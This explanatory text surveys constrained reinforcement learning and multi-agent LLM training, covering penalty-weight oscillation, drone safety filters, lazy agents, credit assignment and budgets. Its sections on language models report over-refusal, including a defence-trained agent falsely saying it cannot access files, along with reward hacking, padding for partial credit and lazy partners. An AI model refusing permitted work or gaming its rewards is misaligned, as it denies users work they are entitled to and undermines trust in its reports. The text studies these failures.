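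Suppose the operator of the mobile network wants to use as little power as possible while keeping the average delay to at most 25 ms. The best single setting is normal server speed with the lightly loaded cell on, which gives 20 ms at 10 kW. Switching that cell off gives 30 ms at 7 kW, which exceeds the limit, but an agent that switches it off half the time averages 25 ms at 8.5 kW. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under such limits may have to randomise for this reason.

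The limit applies only to the average, so this agent's delay is 30 ms half the time. Some limits, such as the maximum force in a robot's joints, have to hold at every moment because exceeding them even once can break the hardware. Learning under these limits is much harder, and engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter that changes or blocks dangerous actions.

Training usually handles an average limit by turning it back into a penalty. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a number called the Lagrange multiplier. It acts as a price for each unit of cost. At 0.3 kW per millisecond, the two settings with normal speed are equally good, because 10 + 0.3 × 20 and 7 + 0.3 × 30 both equal 16. That is the same exchange rate as the weight of 3.33 ms per kilowatt at which the single agent changed its choice earlier. The difference is that nobody has to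 guess it, because training adjusts the price after each round:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α × (cost − d))

The step size α sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when the cost is above the limit, which pushes the agent towards safer behaviour, and falls when the cost is below it. The weight can't go below zero, since a negative weight would reward the agent for causing delay.

### How the price overshoots

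This rule would work well in the example if the agent responded to the penalty weight immediately. The penalty weight would hover around 0.3, and the agent would alternate between the two settings with normal speed. But a neural network needs many updates to change its behaviour, and the penalty weight keeps rising in the meantime.

Suppose the penalty weight starts at 0.05, α is 0.02, and the agent responds optimally in each round to the penalty weight from six rounds earlier. The delay limit is still 25 ms.

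| Rounds | Server speed | Lightly loaded cell | Delay | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Normal | Off | 30 ms | rises from 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 10–14 | Normal | On | 20 ms | falls to 0.45 |
| 15–17 | Fast | On | 15 ms | falls to 0 |
| 18–21 | Normal | On | 20 ms | stays at 0 |
| From 22 | Normal | Off | 30 ms | rises again |

The penalty weight passes 0.3 after three rounds, which is high enough, but the agent does not react until round 10, when the weight has reached 0.95. Above 0.8, the agent's best choice is to use fast servers with the cell on, so in rounds 15 to 17 it uses 14 kW to keep the delay 10 ms lower than the operator asked for. The weight then drops to zero and the agent breaks the limit again. Stopping training in round 16 would therefore produce an overcautious agent, while stopping in round 25 would produce one that violates the limit.

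This is the same kind of cycling as in the xy game. Training adjusts the agent to raise the penalised reward and adjusts the penalty weight to lower it, so the two behave like learners with opposed goals. Even a single agent can therefore fail to settle once its training includes a limit.

The plain rule sets the penalty weight using only the sum of past violations. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in control engineering, adds a term proportional to the current violation and another proportional to how fast the violation is changing. With a proportional gain of 0.05, the penalty weight in the example would fall by 0.5 as soon as the delay dropped from 30 to 20 ms, even before the sum began to shrink.

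Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, agree that PID control reduces the oscillation, but add that multiplier methods remain very sensitive to their settings. A steadier multiplier also does not guarantee that the agent will complete its task. In the driving task of Mani and colleagues, a PID method succeeded only about 8% of the time, although they had difficulty training several of the standard methods on that task.

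Hazra and colleagues propose to do without the multiplier and use a penalty that sets in gradually. Many penalties are zero until the agent breaks the limit and then rise sharply, which can make training unstable near the limit. Theirs depends on x, the estimated amount by which the cost exceeds the limit:

- if x is zero or more, the penalty is x;
- if x is negative, the penalty is α(e^(x/α) − 1), which is also negative and so acts as a bonus.

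In this formula, α is the largest possible bonus. If α is 0.5, an agent that stays 0.5 below the limit gets a bonus of 0.32, and one that stays 2 below it gets 0.49. If the bonus kept growing instead of levelling off, it would reward the agent for staying ever farther from danger, even if the agent then never reached its goal.

A gradual penalty makes the trade-off between reward and safety smoother, but an engineer still has to tune the bonus. With simulated running robots, an α of 0.1 brought higher rewards but frequent violations, while 0.5 kept the agents within the limit with a reasonable reward. Larger values improved safety only a little more. In another set of tasks, the method complied with the limits better than its competitors in most cases but earned a slightly lower reward.

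### When separate limits leave nothing permitted

When several agents each have a reasonable limit, the limits together can rule out every action. Suppose the delay agent must keep the delay at or below 18 ms, and the energy agent must keep power at or below 12 kW. The only setting that meets the delay limit is fast servers with the cell on, which is also the only setting that breaks the power limit. These agents are incompatible under Zolghadr and colleagues' definition. A filter that blocks every change that would break either limit leaves the network as it is, even though the current setting also breaks one of them. Any component that approves actions at run time has the same problem.

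Limits that are compatible at first can also become impossible to satisfy together a few seconds later. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) simulated three air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air and can turn only slowly. Any two of them could have avoided each other from their starting positions. But turning away from one aircraft brought another closer, and the three came within the minimum safe distance even though all were trying to stay apart.

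Their safety filter works on one pair at a time. For each pair, it uses a precomputed margin B, the closest distance that the two will reach if both do their best to stay apart, minus the required distance. The filter changes the two agents' intended actions as little as possible while ensuring that

rate of change of B ≥ −γB

where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 100 metres may shrink by at most 50 metres per second, and a margin of 10 metres by at most 5. The margin can approach zero but never cross it. An agent with several neighbours applies the filter to the one with the smallest margin.

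A filter that is active from the start can stop agents from exploring enough to learn the task. Choi and colleagues therefore used a training curriculum with no filter or safety penalty in the first half. They then switched the filter on and gradually increased the required distance from zero to its full value. They also added a penalty for approaching other agents, but only when more than one was nearby. The filter can handle a single neighbour, so penalising every encounter would have made the agents needlessly cautious.

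In a test, three small drones each had to fly through two shared waypoints before landing. Drones trained with this method finished in 12.95 seconds. Drones trained without the filter but flown with it took 25.29 seconds. They had learned to fly in a way the filter did not allow, so it kept one of them away from the others at a waypoint, and that drone had to come round again.

The air-taxi simulations separate the effects of the filter and the crowding penalty. Eight aircraft merged into one corridor in the first scenario, and 16 crossed at an intersection in the second. Near-collisions are given as a share of recorded time steps.

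| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter with curriculum | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter with curriculum and crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest and had the fewest near-collisions in both scenarios. But at the intersection it was barely safer than training with no safety measures, and using the filter without the penalty more than doubled the near-collisions. The filter's guarantee covers only pairs of agents, and extending it to larger groups remains an open problem.

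A low rate of dangerous encounters can be misleading by itself. Choi and colleagues compared nine versions of the training with simulated drones that had two waypoints each. In the version with the least crowding, several drones crowded together 2.7% of the time, half the 5.4% under the full method. But its drones reached only 1.26 waypoints on average, compared with 1.78 under the full method.

### Warning the others instead of slowing down

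If accidents happen because agents don't know what their partners are about to do, a penalty makes every agent more careful everywhere without determining which one should give way. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) lets teams with a shared reward exchange warnings. Each agent predicts from its own observations whether it will incur a safety cost in the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, it posts a message to a shared memory. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, its intended movement and a signal about whether it will yield. The other agents use these messages when choosing their actions. Training still uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

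On four tasks in which teams controlled simulated running robots, the cost budget was 25 per episode. A standard multiplier method ended with an average cost of 1.5, leaving 94% of the budget unused, while Co2PO ended at 12.3. Co2PO's best score within the budget averaged 1,709, about 7% higher than the standard method's 1,593.

Part of the standard method's caution may come from its settings, since a multiplier that starts too high and falls too slowly can keep agents too cautious, just as an overshoot can. The standard method's multiplier started at 0.78 with a step size of 0.00001, while Co2PO's started at 0.1 with a step size 50 times larger. If the update uses the costs as reported, a team that stays 23.5 below its budget lowers the standard method's multiplier by about 0.0002 per update, so the multiplier would take more than 3,000 updates to reach zero.

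The better scores seem to come almost entirely from the messages, and probably not from the settings. When Patel and Truong removed the shared memory and left the rest of the training unchanged, the best score within the budget fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on another. Those scores are close to the standard method's 1,904 and 1,374 on what appear to be the same two tasks. Sending messages at every step worked less well than sending them only when the risk was high.

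The improvement came with many more accidents during training. Co2PO's average cost peaked at more than five times the budget, and between 29% and 45% of its test episodes over the course of training exceeded the limit, while the standard method never exceeded it. Such violations may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for agents that learn on a live network. Messages were also not always enough, since no method met the budget in two of three harder navigation tasks.

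### Language models that refuse harmless work

An LLM can avoid danger by declining the task. Safety training often increases over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests or safe actions. An unnecessary refusal in a chat deprives the user of one answer, but it can make an agent fail its whole task because the agent has to complete many steps in sequence.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, measured this effect for training meant to protect agents from malicious instructions in the material they read. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after this training, on 97 harmless office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Agents had at most ten steps per task.

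| Model | Defence training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The first action shows the problem most clearly, because the agent has read only its instructions and the task, neither of which contains anything suspicious. Even so, models with SecAlign refused to use their tools at this point in almost half of the tasks. One task was to find a quarterly report in a documents folder. The original Llama model listed the folder's contents and finished in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it could not access files, and gave similar replies at each retry until it ran out of steps.

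StruQ's failures, by contrast, look more like a loss of skill than an excess of caution. About 70% of its first actions were malformed commands that the surrounding software could not carry out, and only 5% to 8% were refusals. A remedy for over-refusal might not fix this.

The completion figures are harder to interpret because, at later steps, 30% of the tool outputs contained phrases that resembled attacks. Li and Zhao added these to test whether wording alone would trigger a refusal. The tasks were still harmless, but an ordinary office would contain fewer such phrases. An early failure also didn't always prevent the model from completing a task. The Llama model with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80%, so it must usually have recovered on a retry.

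Li and Zhao attribute the damage to shortcuts. If certain words or formats appear mostly in the attack examples, a model can do well in training by reacting to those features without learning what makes an instruction dangerous. In a separate test that supports this explanation, models with StruQ or SecAlign refused between 25% and 71% of harmless technical documents that used security vocabulary, while the original Llama 3 and Mistral models refused none.

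The paper's broader conclusion, that defence training makes agents fundamentally unreliable, is stronger than its results support. The defence-trained Meta SecAlign completed almost as many tasks as the undefended Llama model, although the two were based on slightly different versions of Llama, and it refused almost no harmless documents. So the harm depends on how developers do the training. The tested models are also much smaller than today's leading ones, which may be better at telling dangerous instructions from harmless ones.

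Wrongful refusals could add up in a team. If five agents handle a task one after another and each wrongly refuses 5% of the time, 23% of the tasks fail unless somebody retries them, even though each agent would look reliable when tested alone.

### Making blanket refusal unprofitable

If training contains only harmful requests and rewards only safe answers, a model that refuses everything earns the maximum reward. The simplest correction is to add harmless requests and reward the model for helping with them. Suppose a share q of the training requests are harmless. A model that refuses everything earns 1 on each harmful request and 0 on each harmless one, for an average of 1 − q. A more selective model might help with 80% of the harmless requests and handle 90% of the harmful ones safely, for an average of 0.8q + 0.9(1 − q).

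If 10% of requests are harmless, refusing everything earns 0.90 and being selective earns 0.89. If 20% are harmless, refusing everything earns 0.80 and being selective earns 0.88. So a small share of harmless requests may not be enough to favor being selective, and the share needed depends on how often the model makes mistakes when it tries to be selective.

Developers who train with GRPO also do better to include harmless tasks from the start than to add them once the model consistently refuses. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score. So a model that refuses a harmless task in every attempt can't learn from that task to stop refusing, much as the agent that stopped acting after an early accident couldn't learn to act again.

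Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mixed harmless tasks into their training for this purpose. They also changed how the model learns from harmful requests. Many requests have both a dangerous and an innocent reading, and a model that stops reasoning at the first hint of danger never works out which one applies. Their method applies two opposed rewards within a single response, one for considering unsafe interpretations in the reasoning and one for giving a safe final answer.

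Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole response did not work. The answers' safety was already high, so it stopped improving early, and the reasoning reward then dominated training. The unsafe reasoning spread to harmless tasks and made the answers there less helpful. Leaving out the attempts whose answers were already fully safe had the opposite effect, and the model stopped exploring. Training succeeded when Kim and Kumar calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer and applied each only to its own part of the text.

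A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.930 on a combined measure of how often it stayed safe under attack and how often it answered harmless requests that sounded suspicious. A model trained with a reward on the answer alone scored 0.892, and one trained on the summed rewards scored 0.910. An earlier model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

However, the combined score is a lenient test of over-refusal. It is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared rates), so a model that was perfectly safe but refused every harmless request would still score 0.71, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average. A model can also answer a request without being useful. The results cover only single responses, so they do not show whether the method would help an agent through a task with many steps.

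### When quitting is the better choice

An agent should sometimes stop before finishing a task. If a user asks it to give "Alice" access to a house and the address book lists two Alices, it should ask which one rather than guess. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether LLM agents can judge when to stop without further training. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving, for example, bank accounts, medical records and door locks. One version of the prompt did not mention quitting, one allowed it, and one required it whenever the agent could not rule out harm or needed more information.

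Another language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised safety by only 0.17 on average because most models continued anyway. The explicit requirement raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

That small average loss hides large differences between models. Several of the openly available models hardly ever quit, and some of them became slightly more helpful. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Three of them show how much the cost can vary:

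| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks, yet its helpfulness score barely fell. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The starting scores fit this explanation, because a model that starts at about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness can't fall far. GPT-5, which started with the highest scores, quit far less often and still became safer.

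These results do not contradict those of Li and Zhao, because the tasks were different. Every task in the quitting experiment lacked some important detail, and the simulator was designed to create situations in which a careless agent would do harm. The office tasks were harmless, so every refusal there was a loss. An agent that quit 72% of clear, harmless tasks would be nearly useless, and the quitting experiment can't rule out that outcome because it included no such tasks. An engineer who adds such an instruction can check for this problem by running the agent on ordinary tasks with complete instructions and counting how often it still quits.

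## What goes wrong when several language models are fine-tuned as a team?

Most studies of fine-tuning language models as a team give the whole team a single reward, usually for a correct final answer. The difficulties they show therefore arise even when the agents' goals don't conflict. The training method has to determine which agent's contribution earned the reward and how much to change each agent in response.

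The basic method extends GRPO from one model to several. Each of the team's attempts gets one score, and every agent that took part receives the advantage of the whole attempt. Zhang's survey lists MAGRPO as one such method. The agents may share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, or each may have its own weights. Nearly all the models trained in the experiments below have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

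### One baseline for agents with different jobs

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, traced one cause of unstable training to the baseline. They trained a team of three agents that answers questions using a search engine. A verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If not, a search agent writes a query; otherwise, an answer agent writes the answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a small deduction for invalid output.

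All three agents receive the same reward in each run, but their average rewards per output differ because the number of times each agent acts varies from run to run. If the team succeeds in half its runs, and the search agent acts once in each successful run and three times in each failed one, only 25% of the search agent's outputs come from successful runs.

In GRPO's advantage, (R − μ)/σ, the mean μ and standard deviation σ are here those of the whole team's rewards. The gradient from one output is this advantage times a vector z, the change of weights that makes the output more likely. To find out how large agent k's gradients become, Feng and colleagues average their squared length over that agent's outputs. Write μₖ and σₖ for the mean and standard deviation of the reward over those outputs. The average of (R − μ)² is then σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)², which gives

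average squared gradient ≈ average of |z|² × (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

The approximation leaves out a term for the correlation between the two factors, which is usually much smaller in practice.

Suppose the team succeeds in 90% of its runs, but only 50% of the search agent's outputs belong to successful runs. A pass/fail reward with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), so σ² is 0.09 for the team and σₖ² is 0.25 for the agent. The squared difference between their means is 0.16. The squared gradient is therefore (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6, times as large as it would be with a baseline suited to the agent. This happens because a success gets an advantage of only +0.33 while a failure gets −3, and half of this agent's outputs come from failed runs even though the team rarely fails.

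If the team succeeds half the time, a success has an advantage of +1 and a failure has an advantage of −1. Both values square to 1, so there is no inflation, whatever the agent's own success rate. The risk is greatest when the team nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so training can start smoothly and become unstable as the team improves.

The remedy is to calculate each agent's advantages from the mean and standard deviation of its own rewards, much as the multi-reward methods described earlier normalise each reward separately. Feng and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on seven sets of questions. Each agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its own weights. The third column applies each version to the invented example above.

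| Mean | Standard deviation | Inflation in the example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's | Team's | 4.6 | 28.0% |
| Agent's | Team's | 2.8 | 39.1% |
| Team's | Agent's | 1.6 | 42.9% |
| Agent's | Agent's | 1 | 43.8% |

The team with ordinary training did far worse than a single model trained with GRPO, which scored 42.1%. The team had learned never to call the search agent. Feng and colleagues don't identify which agent caused this, but the verifier decides whether to call the search agent.

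The formula can't explain the whole collapse. With the five attempts per question used here, no advantage can be larger than 2 in either direction, so by the paper's definitions the team baseline can at most double the typical length of an agent's gradient. In the failed run, the search agent's gradient rose above 80 and then stopped being a valid number. The rest of the rise must have come from z, perhaps because each oversized update made the model more sensitive to the next. Numerical breakdown may also have caused part of the damage.

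This collapse was the exception. When the three agents shared one set of weights, the same model scored 41.5% with ordinary training and 42.5% with per-agent normalisation. Across the four combinations of model size and weight sharing in the search task, per-agent normalisation raised accuracy by 15.2% in relative terms, but only by about 5% if the collapsed run is left out. The relative gain was 5.6% in a mathematics task, where a solver proposes answers and a verifier accepts or rejects them. Per-agent normalisation therefore usually improves accuracy modestly and occasionally prevents a collapse, with almost no added overhead.

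### Partners that stop contributing

A team can also fail in a way that is hard to notice, with one agent doing all the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found "lazy" agents, which leave the work to their partner, in teams trained with an earlier method, ReMA, to solve mathematics problems. In these teams, a planning agent decides what to do next and a reasoning agent carries it out, and they take turns until the planner declares the problem finished. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts.

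One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent an empty reply. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent repeated 2,520. In a team trained with the paper's improved method, the planner asked the reasoning agent to count the letters first. The reasoning agent found both repeated letters and reached the correct answer, 1,260.

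Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model from reading one step of the conversation and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoning agent had much less than the planner, and over a longer training run its influence fell almost to zero. The researchers had not expected this in a team that takes turns, because an empty reply immediately leaves the partner with less to work with.

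The accuracy figures for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, were:

| Team | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, prompt forbids empty replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with the improved method, Dr. MAMR | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of three problems and could easily be chance. The 20-problem gap between the two training methods is less likely to be chance. Over seven mathematics tests, ReMA improved the team's average from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single model trained with GRPO reached 55.1%. The larger concern is therefore that ReMA improved the team less than GRPO improved a single model.

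### Does averaging over turns cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues attribute lazy agents to ReMA's training formula, which divides each run's contribution to the update by T, its number of turns, so that long runs don't dominate. A turn in a two-turn run then has a weight of 1/2, and a turn in a six-turn run has a weight of 1/6. If a short and a long run branch off from the same point and both succeed, training reinforces the short one more strongly. Runs with a lazy agent had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, so on this account training reinforced them more strongly.

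The argument works for successful runs. For failed runs, the paper states that the shorter one receives the smaller penalty, but its formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn of the two-turn run gets −1/2 and each turn of the six-turn run gets −1/6, so the shorter run's penalty per turn is three times as large, just as its reward would be if both runs succeeded.

Under GRPO, the two effects can cancel. Suppose the team makes eight attempts, four with two turns and four with six, and half of each kind succeed. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. At the first turn, where the short and long attempts diverge, the short ones contribute 2 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 and the long ones 2 × 1/6 − 2 × 1/6 = 0, so the update favours neither length.

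Now suppose three of the short runs succeed but only one of the long runs does. The short runs contribute +1 and the long runs −0.33, so the model correctly learns to finish early. If the long runs succeed more often, the signs reverse and the model learns to continue. In this simple case, dividing by T changes how fast the model learns to finish early or continue, but never which one it learns.

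Yet removing the factor did help. When the researchers put it back into their improved method, accuracy fell on all four tests they reported, for instance from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. The harm probably doesn't arise in quite the way the paper describes. It may come from noise, because heavier weights make the updates from short runs more erratic, and a team that drifts into finishing early no longer produces the long runs that could correct it. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, found no method that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop.

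### Which message earned the reward?

Both problems involve credit assignment, which is how to divide a reward among the decisions that led to it. This gets harder as conversations get longer. If a run's score is the sum of T independent contributions that vary equally, the correlation between any one contribution and the score is 1/√T. The correlation is 0.32 with 10 contributions and 0.03 with 1,000, so detecting the effect of one contribution with the same reliability takes about 100 times as many runs when there are 1,000.

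Uniform credit works even worse when contributions are unequal, as they are in practice. Zhang's survey gives the example of a critic whose single message, that a plan will not work, turns a 1,500-step run from failure into success. If every step receives the same advantage, that message gets no more credit than a routine one. Most academic experiments use runs of up to about 100 steps, but Moonshot has reported 1,500 for its team of sub-agents, so published results may overstate how well current methods would work at that scale.

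When Zhang and colleagues tried to remedy this with ReMA by scoring every turn with a second model, training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. According to the survey, scoring each message also encourages padding, because agents can collect more partial credit by writing more.

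Other methods estimate how the team would have done without a given contribution. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages how much an agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. Suppose a planner alone solves 50% of problems, a worker alone 30%, and both together 90%. The planner adds 50 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is 55. The worker adds 30 or 40, so its share is 35. A worker that solves nothing alone and doesn't improve the planner's score gets zero, so laziness isn't rewarded. The calculation grows quickly with team size because it needs a score for every possible line-up, and ten agents can form 1,024. Of the 84 works in the survey, only two attach a reward or credit to individual messages, and only one of them estimates what would have happened if a message had been different.

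Dr. MAMR estimates the effect of each step without extra runs. It removes the step from the conversation and recalculates how likely the next message would have been. Removing a useful instruction changes this likelihood much more than removing an empty reply, which has almost no effect. Because an estimate from one conversation is noisy, the method averages it over steps with nearly the same meaning in other runs. The advantage includes this average with a weight of 0.1, alongside the reward for the final answer.

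A confident but wrong instruction can change a partner's reply completely, so an influential instruction isn't necessarily useful. The reward for the final answer has to correct for that. Still, the influence scores seem to matter more than any other part of the method. Without them, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 45.3% on OlympiadBench and also fell on the other three tests, although one of these, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and the drop there was two problems.

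More active agents also have longer conversations, in which a model can keep relying on its own early mistakes. Dr. MAMR therefore trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier replies and start again when that helps. Training rewards a restart if removing the old replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Models rarely restart unprompted, so the researchers first fine-tuned theirs on conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart. Part of the method's lead over ReMA may come from this extra fine-tuning.

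### Comparing attempts from the same position

GRPO assumes that the attempts it compares started from the same prompt. In a team, this is true only at the first turn. After that, each prompt contains what the other agents wrote, so a programming agent may start from a nearly finished program in one attempt and a broken one in another. The attempt with the nearly finished program will probably score higher, even if the agent does nothing clever.

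Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, form a separate comparison group for each agent at each turn. Running several complete conversations side by side would not provide such groups, because no two would have the same history after the first turn, and a group of one has nothing to compare. Their method, AT-GRPO, works through a single conversation instead:

1. The agent whose turn it is writes four candidate messages from the same position.
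2. The method scores all four and calculates their advantages within that group.
3. The highest-scoring message joins the conversation, and the next agent continues from there.

One method samples four candidate messages at each agent's turn and continues the conversation from the best one. With two agents taking four turns each, this takes 32 messages, the same as four complete conversations. But it requires a score for each message as soon as an agent writes it. Always continuing from the best candidate also means that agents train with partners that look more reliable than they will be in operation.

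The reward for each message is the team's score plus a score for the agent's own role. In a programming team, one agent writes the program and another writes tests for it. The team's score is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's own score depends on whether a known correct solution passes the tester's tests. This role score rules out wrong tests, but not trivial ones that any program would pass. Only the team's score gives the tester a reason to write tests that find mistakes, so even a mild role reward can introduce a competing objective.

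Zhao and colleagues compared AT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on teams of 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The AT-GRPO results are for agents with separate weights.

| Task | Team before training | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, CodeContests | 17.6% | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 28.0% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 36.6% | 33.3% | 57.0% |
| Route planning on a grid | 71% | 96% | 96% |
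| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 16% | 30% | 98% |

Ordinary GRPO made the team worse at programming and mathematics, even though it trained the team on those subjects. On CodeContests, the new method did little more than avoid that damage. On route planning, ordinary GRPO was already good enough. The comparison groups therefore matter a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and the paper doesn't offer a way to tell in advance where they will matter.

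Another experiment shows how closely agents that train together come to depend on each other. It used the route-planning task and a smaller model of 1.7 billion parameters. Two agents trained separately solved 11% and 14.5% of the problems alone, and 16% when paired. Two agents trained together solved 96%, but only 6% after the researchers swapped their roles. Training together is harder in principle, because each agent's partner keeps changing, but here it was the only way to get a team that worked. As a result, an engineer can't replace one member with a model from elsewhere and expect the team to keep working.

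Whether separate weights help depends on the task. With the smaller model, giving each agent its own weights raised average programming accuracy by about 3 percentage points over shared weights, presumably because writing a program and writing tests are different jobs. On OlympiadBench, where both agents mostly reason about mathematics, shared weights scored 39.6% and separate weights 35.2%.

The teams also needed fewer turns per problem as training went on. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a sign of better cooperation, but in ReMA's teams, short conversations coincided with lazy partners. An engineer therefore can't judge a team by the length of its conversations. A more direct check is to replace one agent's messages with blanks and see whether accuracy falls.

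### Training one model and freezing the others

When only one model is trained, the others don't change while it learns, and there is much less doubt about which agent deserves the credit. Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to coordinate three of OpenAI's models: o3, GPT-4.1 and the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. The controller can answer a question itself or query the others and use their replies. Training adjusts only the controller, and only for the words it wrote itself.

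This team does have competing objectives, accuracy and cost. The reward is the answer's accuracy if the run stays within budget and zero otherwise. The controller's prompt specifies whether the budget is low, medium or high, so that one trained model can serve all three. In the MATH500 results, the cost per problem is the reported total divided by 500.

| System | Budget per problem | Actual cost per problem | Correct answers |
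|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | none | 1.13 cents | 93.8% |
| Team, low budget | 0.1 cents | 0.93 cents | 90.0% |
| Team, medium budget | 0.6 cents | 1.25 cents | 94.0% |
| Team, high budget | practically unlimited | 1.17 cents | 95.8% |

With a high budget, the team narrowly beat its best member, o3, on this test and three others, at a slightly higher cost. The controller alone solved only 70.8% of the problems, so a weak model can learn to make good use of stronger ones.

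Training was much less successful at controlling cost. In low-budget mode, the team spent on average about nine times its budget, and in medium mode it spent more than in high mode. Training seems to have favored accuracy over cost, even though every run over budget received no reward. One reason may be that the same weights serve all three modes, so behavior learned in one mode carries over to another. When Jin and colleagues trained a controller with the low budget only, it learned not to rely on o3, but its spending still rose during training.

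The wording of the prompt also affected what the controller could learn. In a version with o3 as the only expert, one prompt forbade expert calls in low-budget mode, and the controller never tried one during training. When a softer prompt only discouraged these calls, the controller learned to make them occasionally. A prompt that forbids an action can thus keep an agent from trying it and learning when it helps.

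Moonshot trains its coordinating model with extra rewards that it later withdraws. According to Zhang's survey, the reward is

task result + λ₁ × speed gained by parallel work + λ₂ × share of sub-agents that finish

The second term encourages the model to try splitting up tasks. If it stayed in place, it would also reward the model for creating sub-agents that do nothing useful. To prevent this, there is a third term, and both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, on a schedule Moonshot has not published. The survey found no team-training method that adjusts such weights automatically, so developers set them by hand.

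If most of the team is frozen, the frozen models can't learn to work with the one being trained. Freezing them makes most sense when they are already strong, or when their owners don't allow anyone else to train them.

### When does a team beat one model?

An engineer could avoid most of these problems by training a single model. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compared how many training examples would be enough in each case. Let d be the effective number of trainable parameters in the single model, d₁ to d_K the numbers in the K agents of a team, and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best possible score. Apart from constants and logarithms, the results are:

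| Arrangement | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| One model | d / ε² |
| Team, independent subtasks | largest dᵢ / ε² |
| Team, each subtask depends on earlier ones | K² × (d₁ + … + d_K) / ε² |

A team of three agents, each a third the size of the single model, needs a third as many examples as that model if the subtasks are independent, but nine times as many if each agent builds on the previous one's work. The nine is K², where K is the number of agents. Errors pass from one agent to the next, so the proof requires each agent to be K times as accurate, and the number of examples grows with the square of the accuracy. If the agents build on each other's work and each is as large as the single model, the team needs 27 times as many examples.

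These formulas give the number of examples that is sufficient, not the number that is necessary, so a team could do much better than its formula suggests. Small experiments were consistent with the formulas, though. Su and Wu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. A team learned faster than a single model when the task was to answer several unrelated questions, but the single model learned faster when one agent had to think through a problem and the next had to solve it.

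Designers sometimes reward each agent separately for its own part even though the parts affect one another. Su and Wu measure the resulting error by α, the largest possible gap between the combined separate rewards and the true reward. In the formula for independent subtasks, the tolerance ε then becomes ε − 2α. If ε is 0.1, an α of 0.025 quadruples the number of examples needed, and an α of 0.05 or more removes the guarantee.

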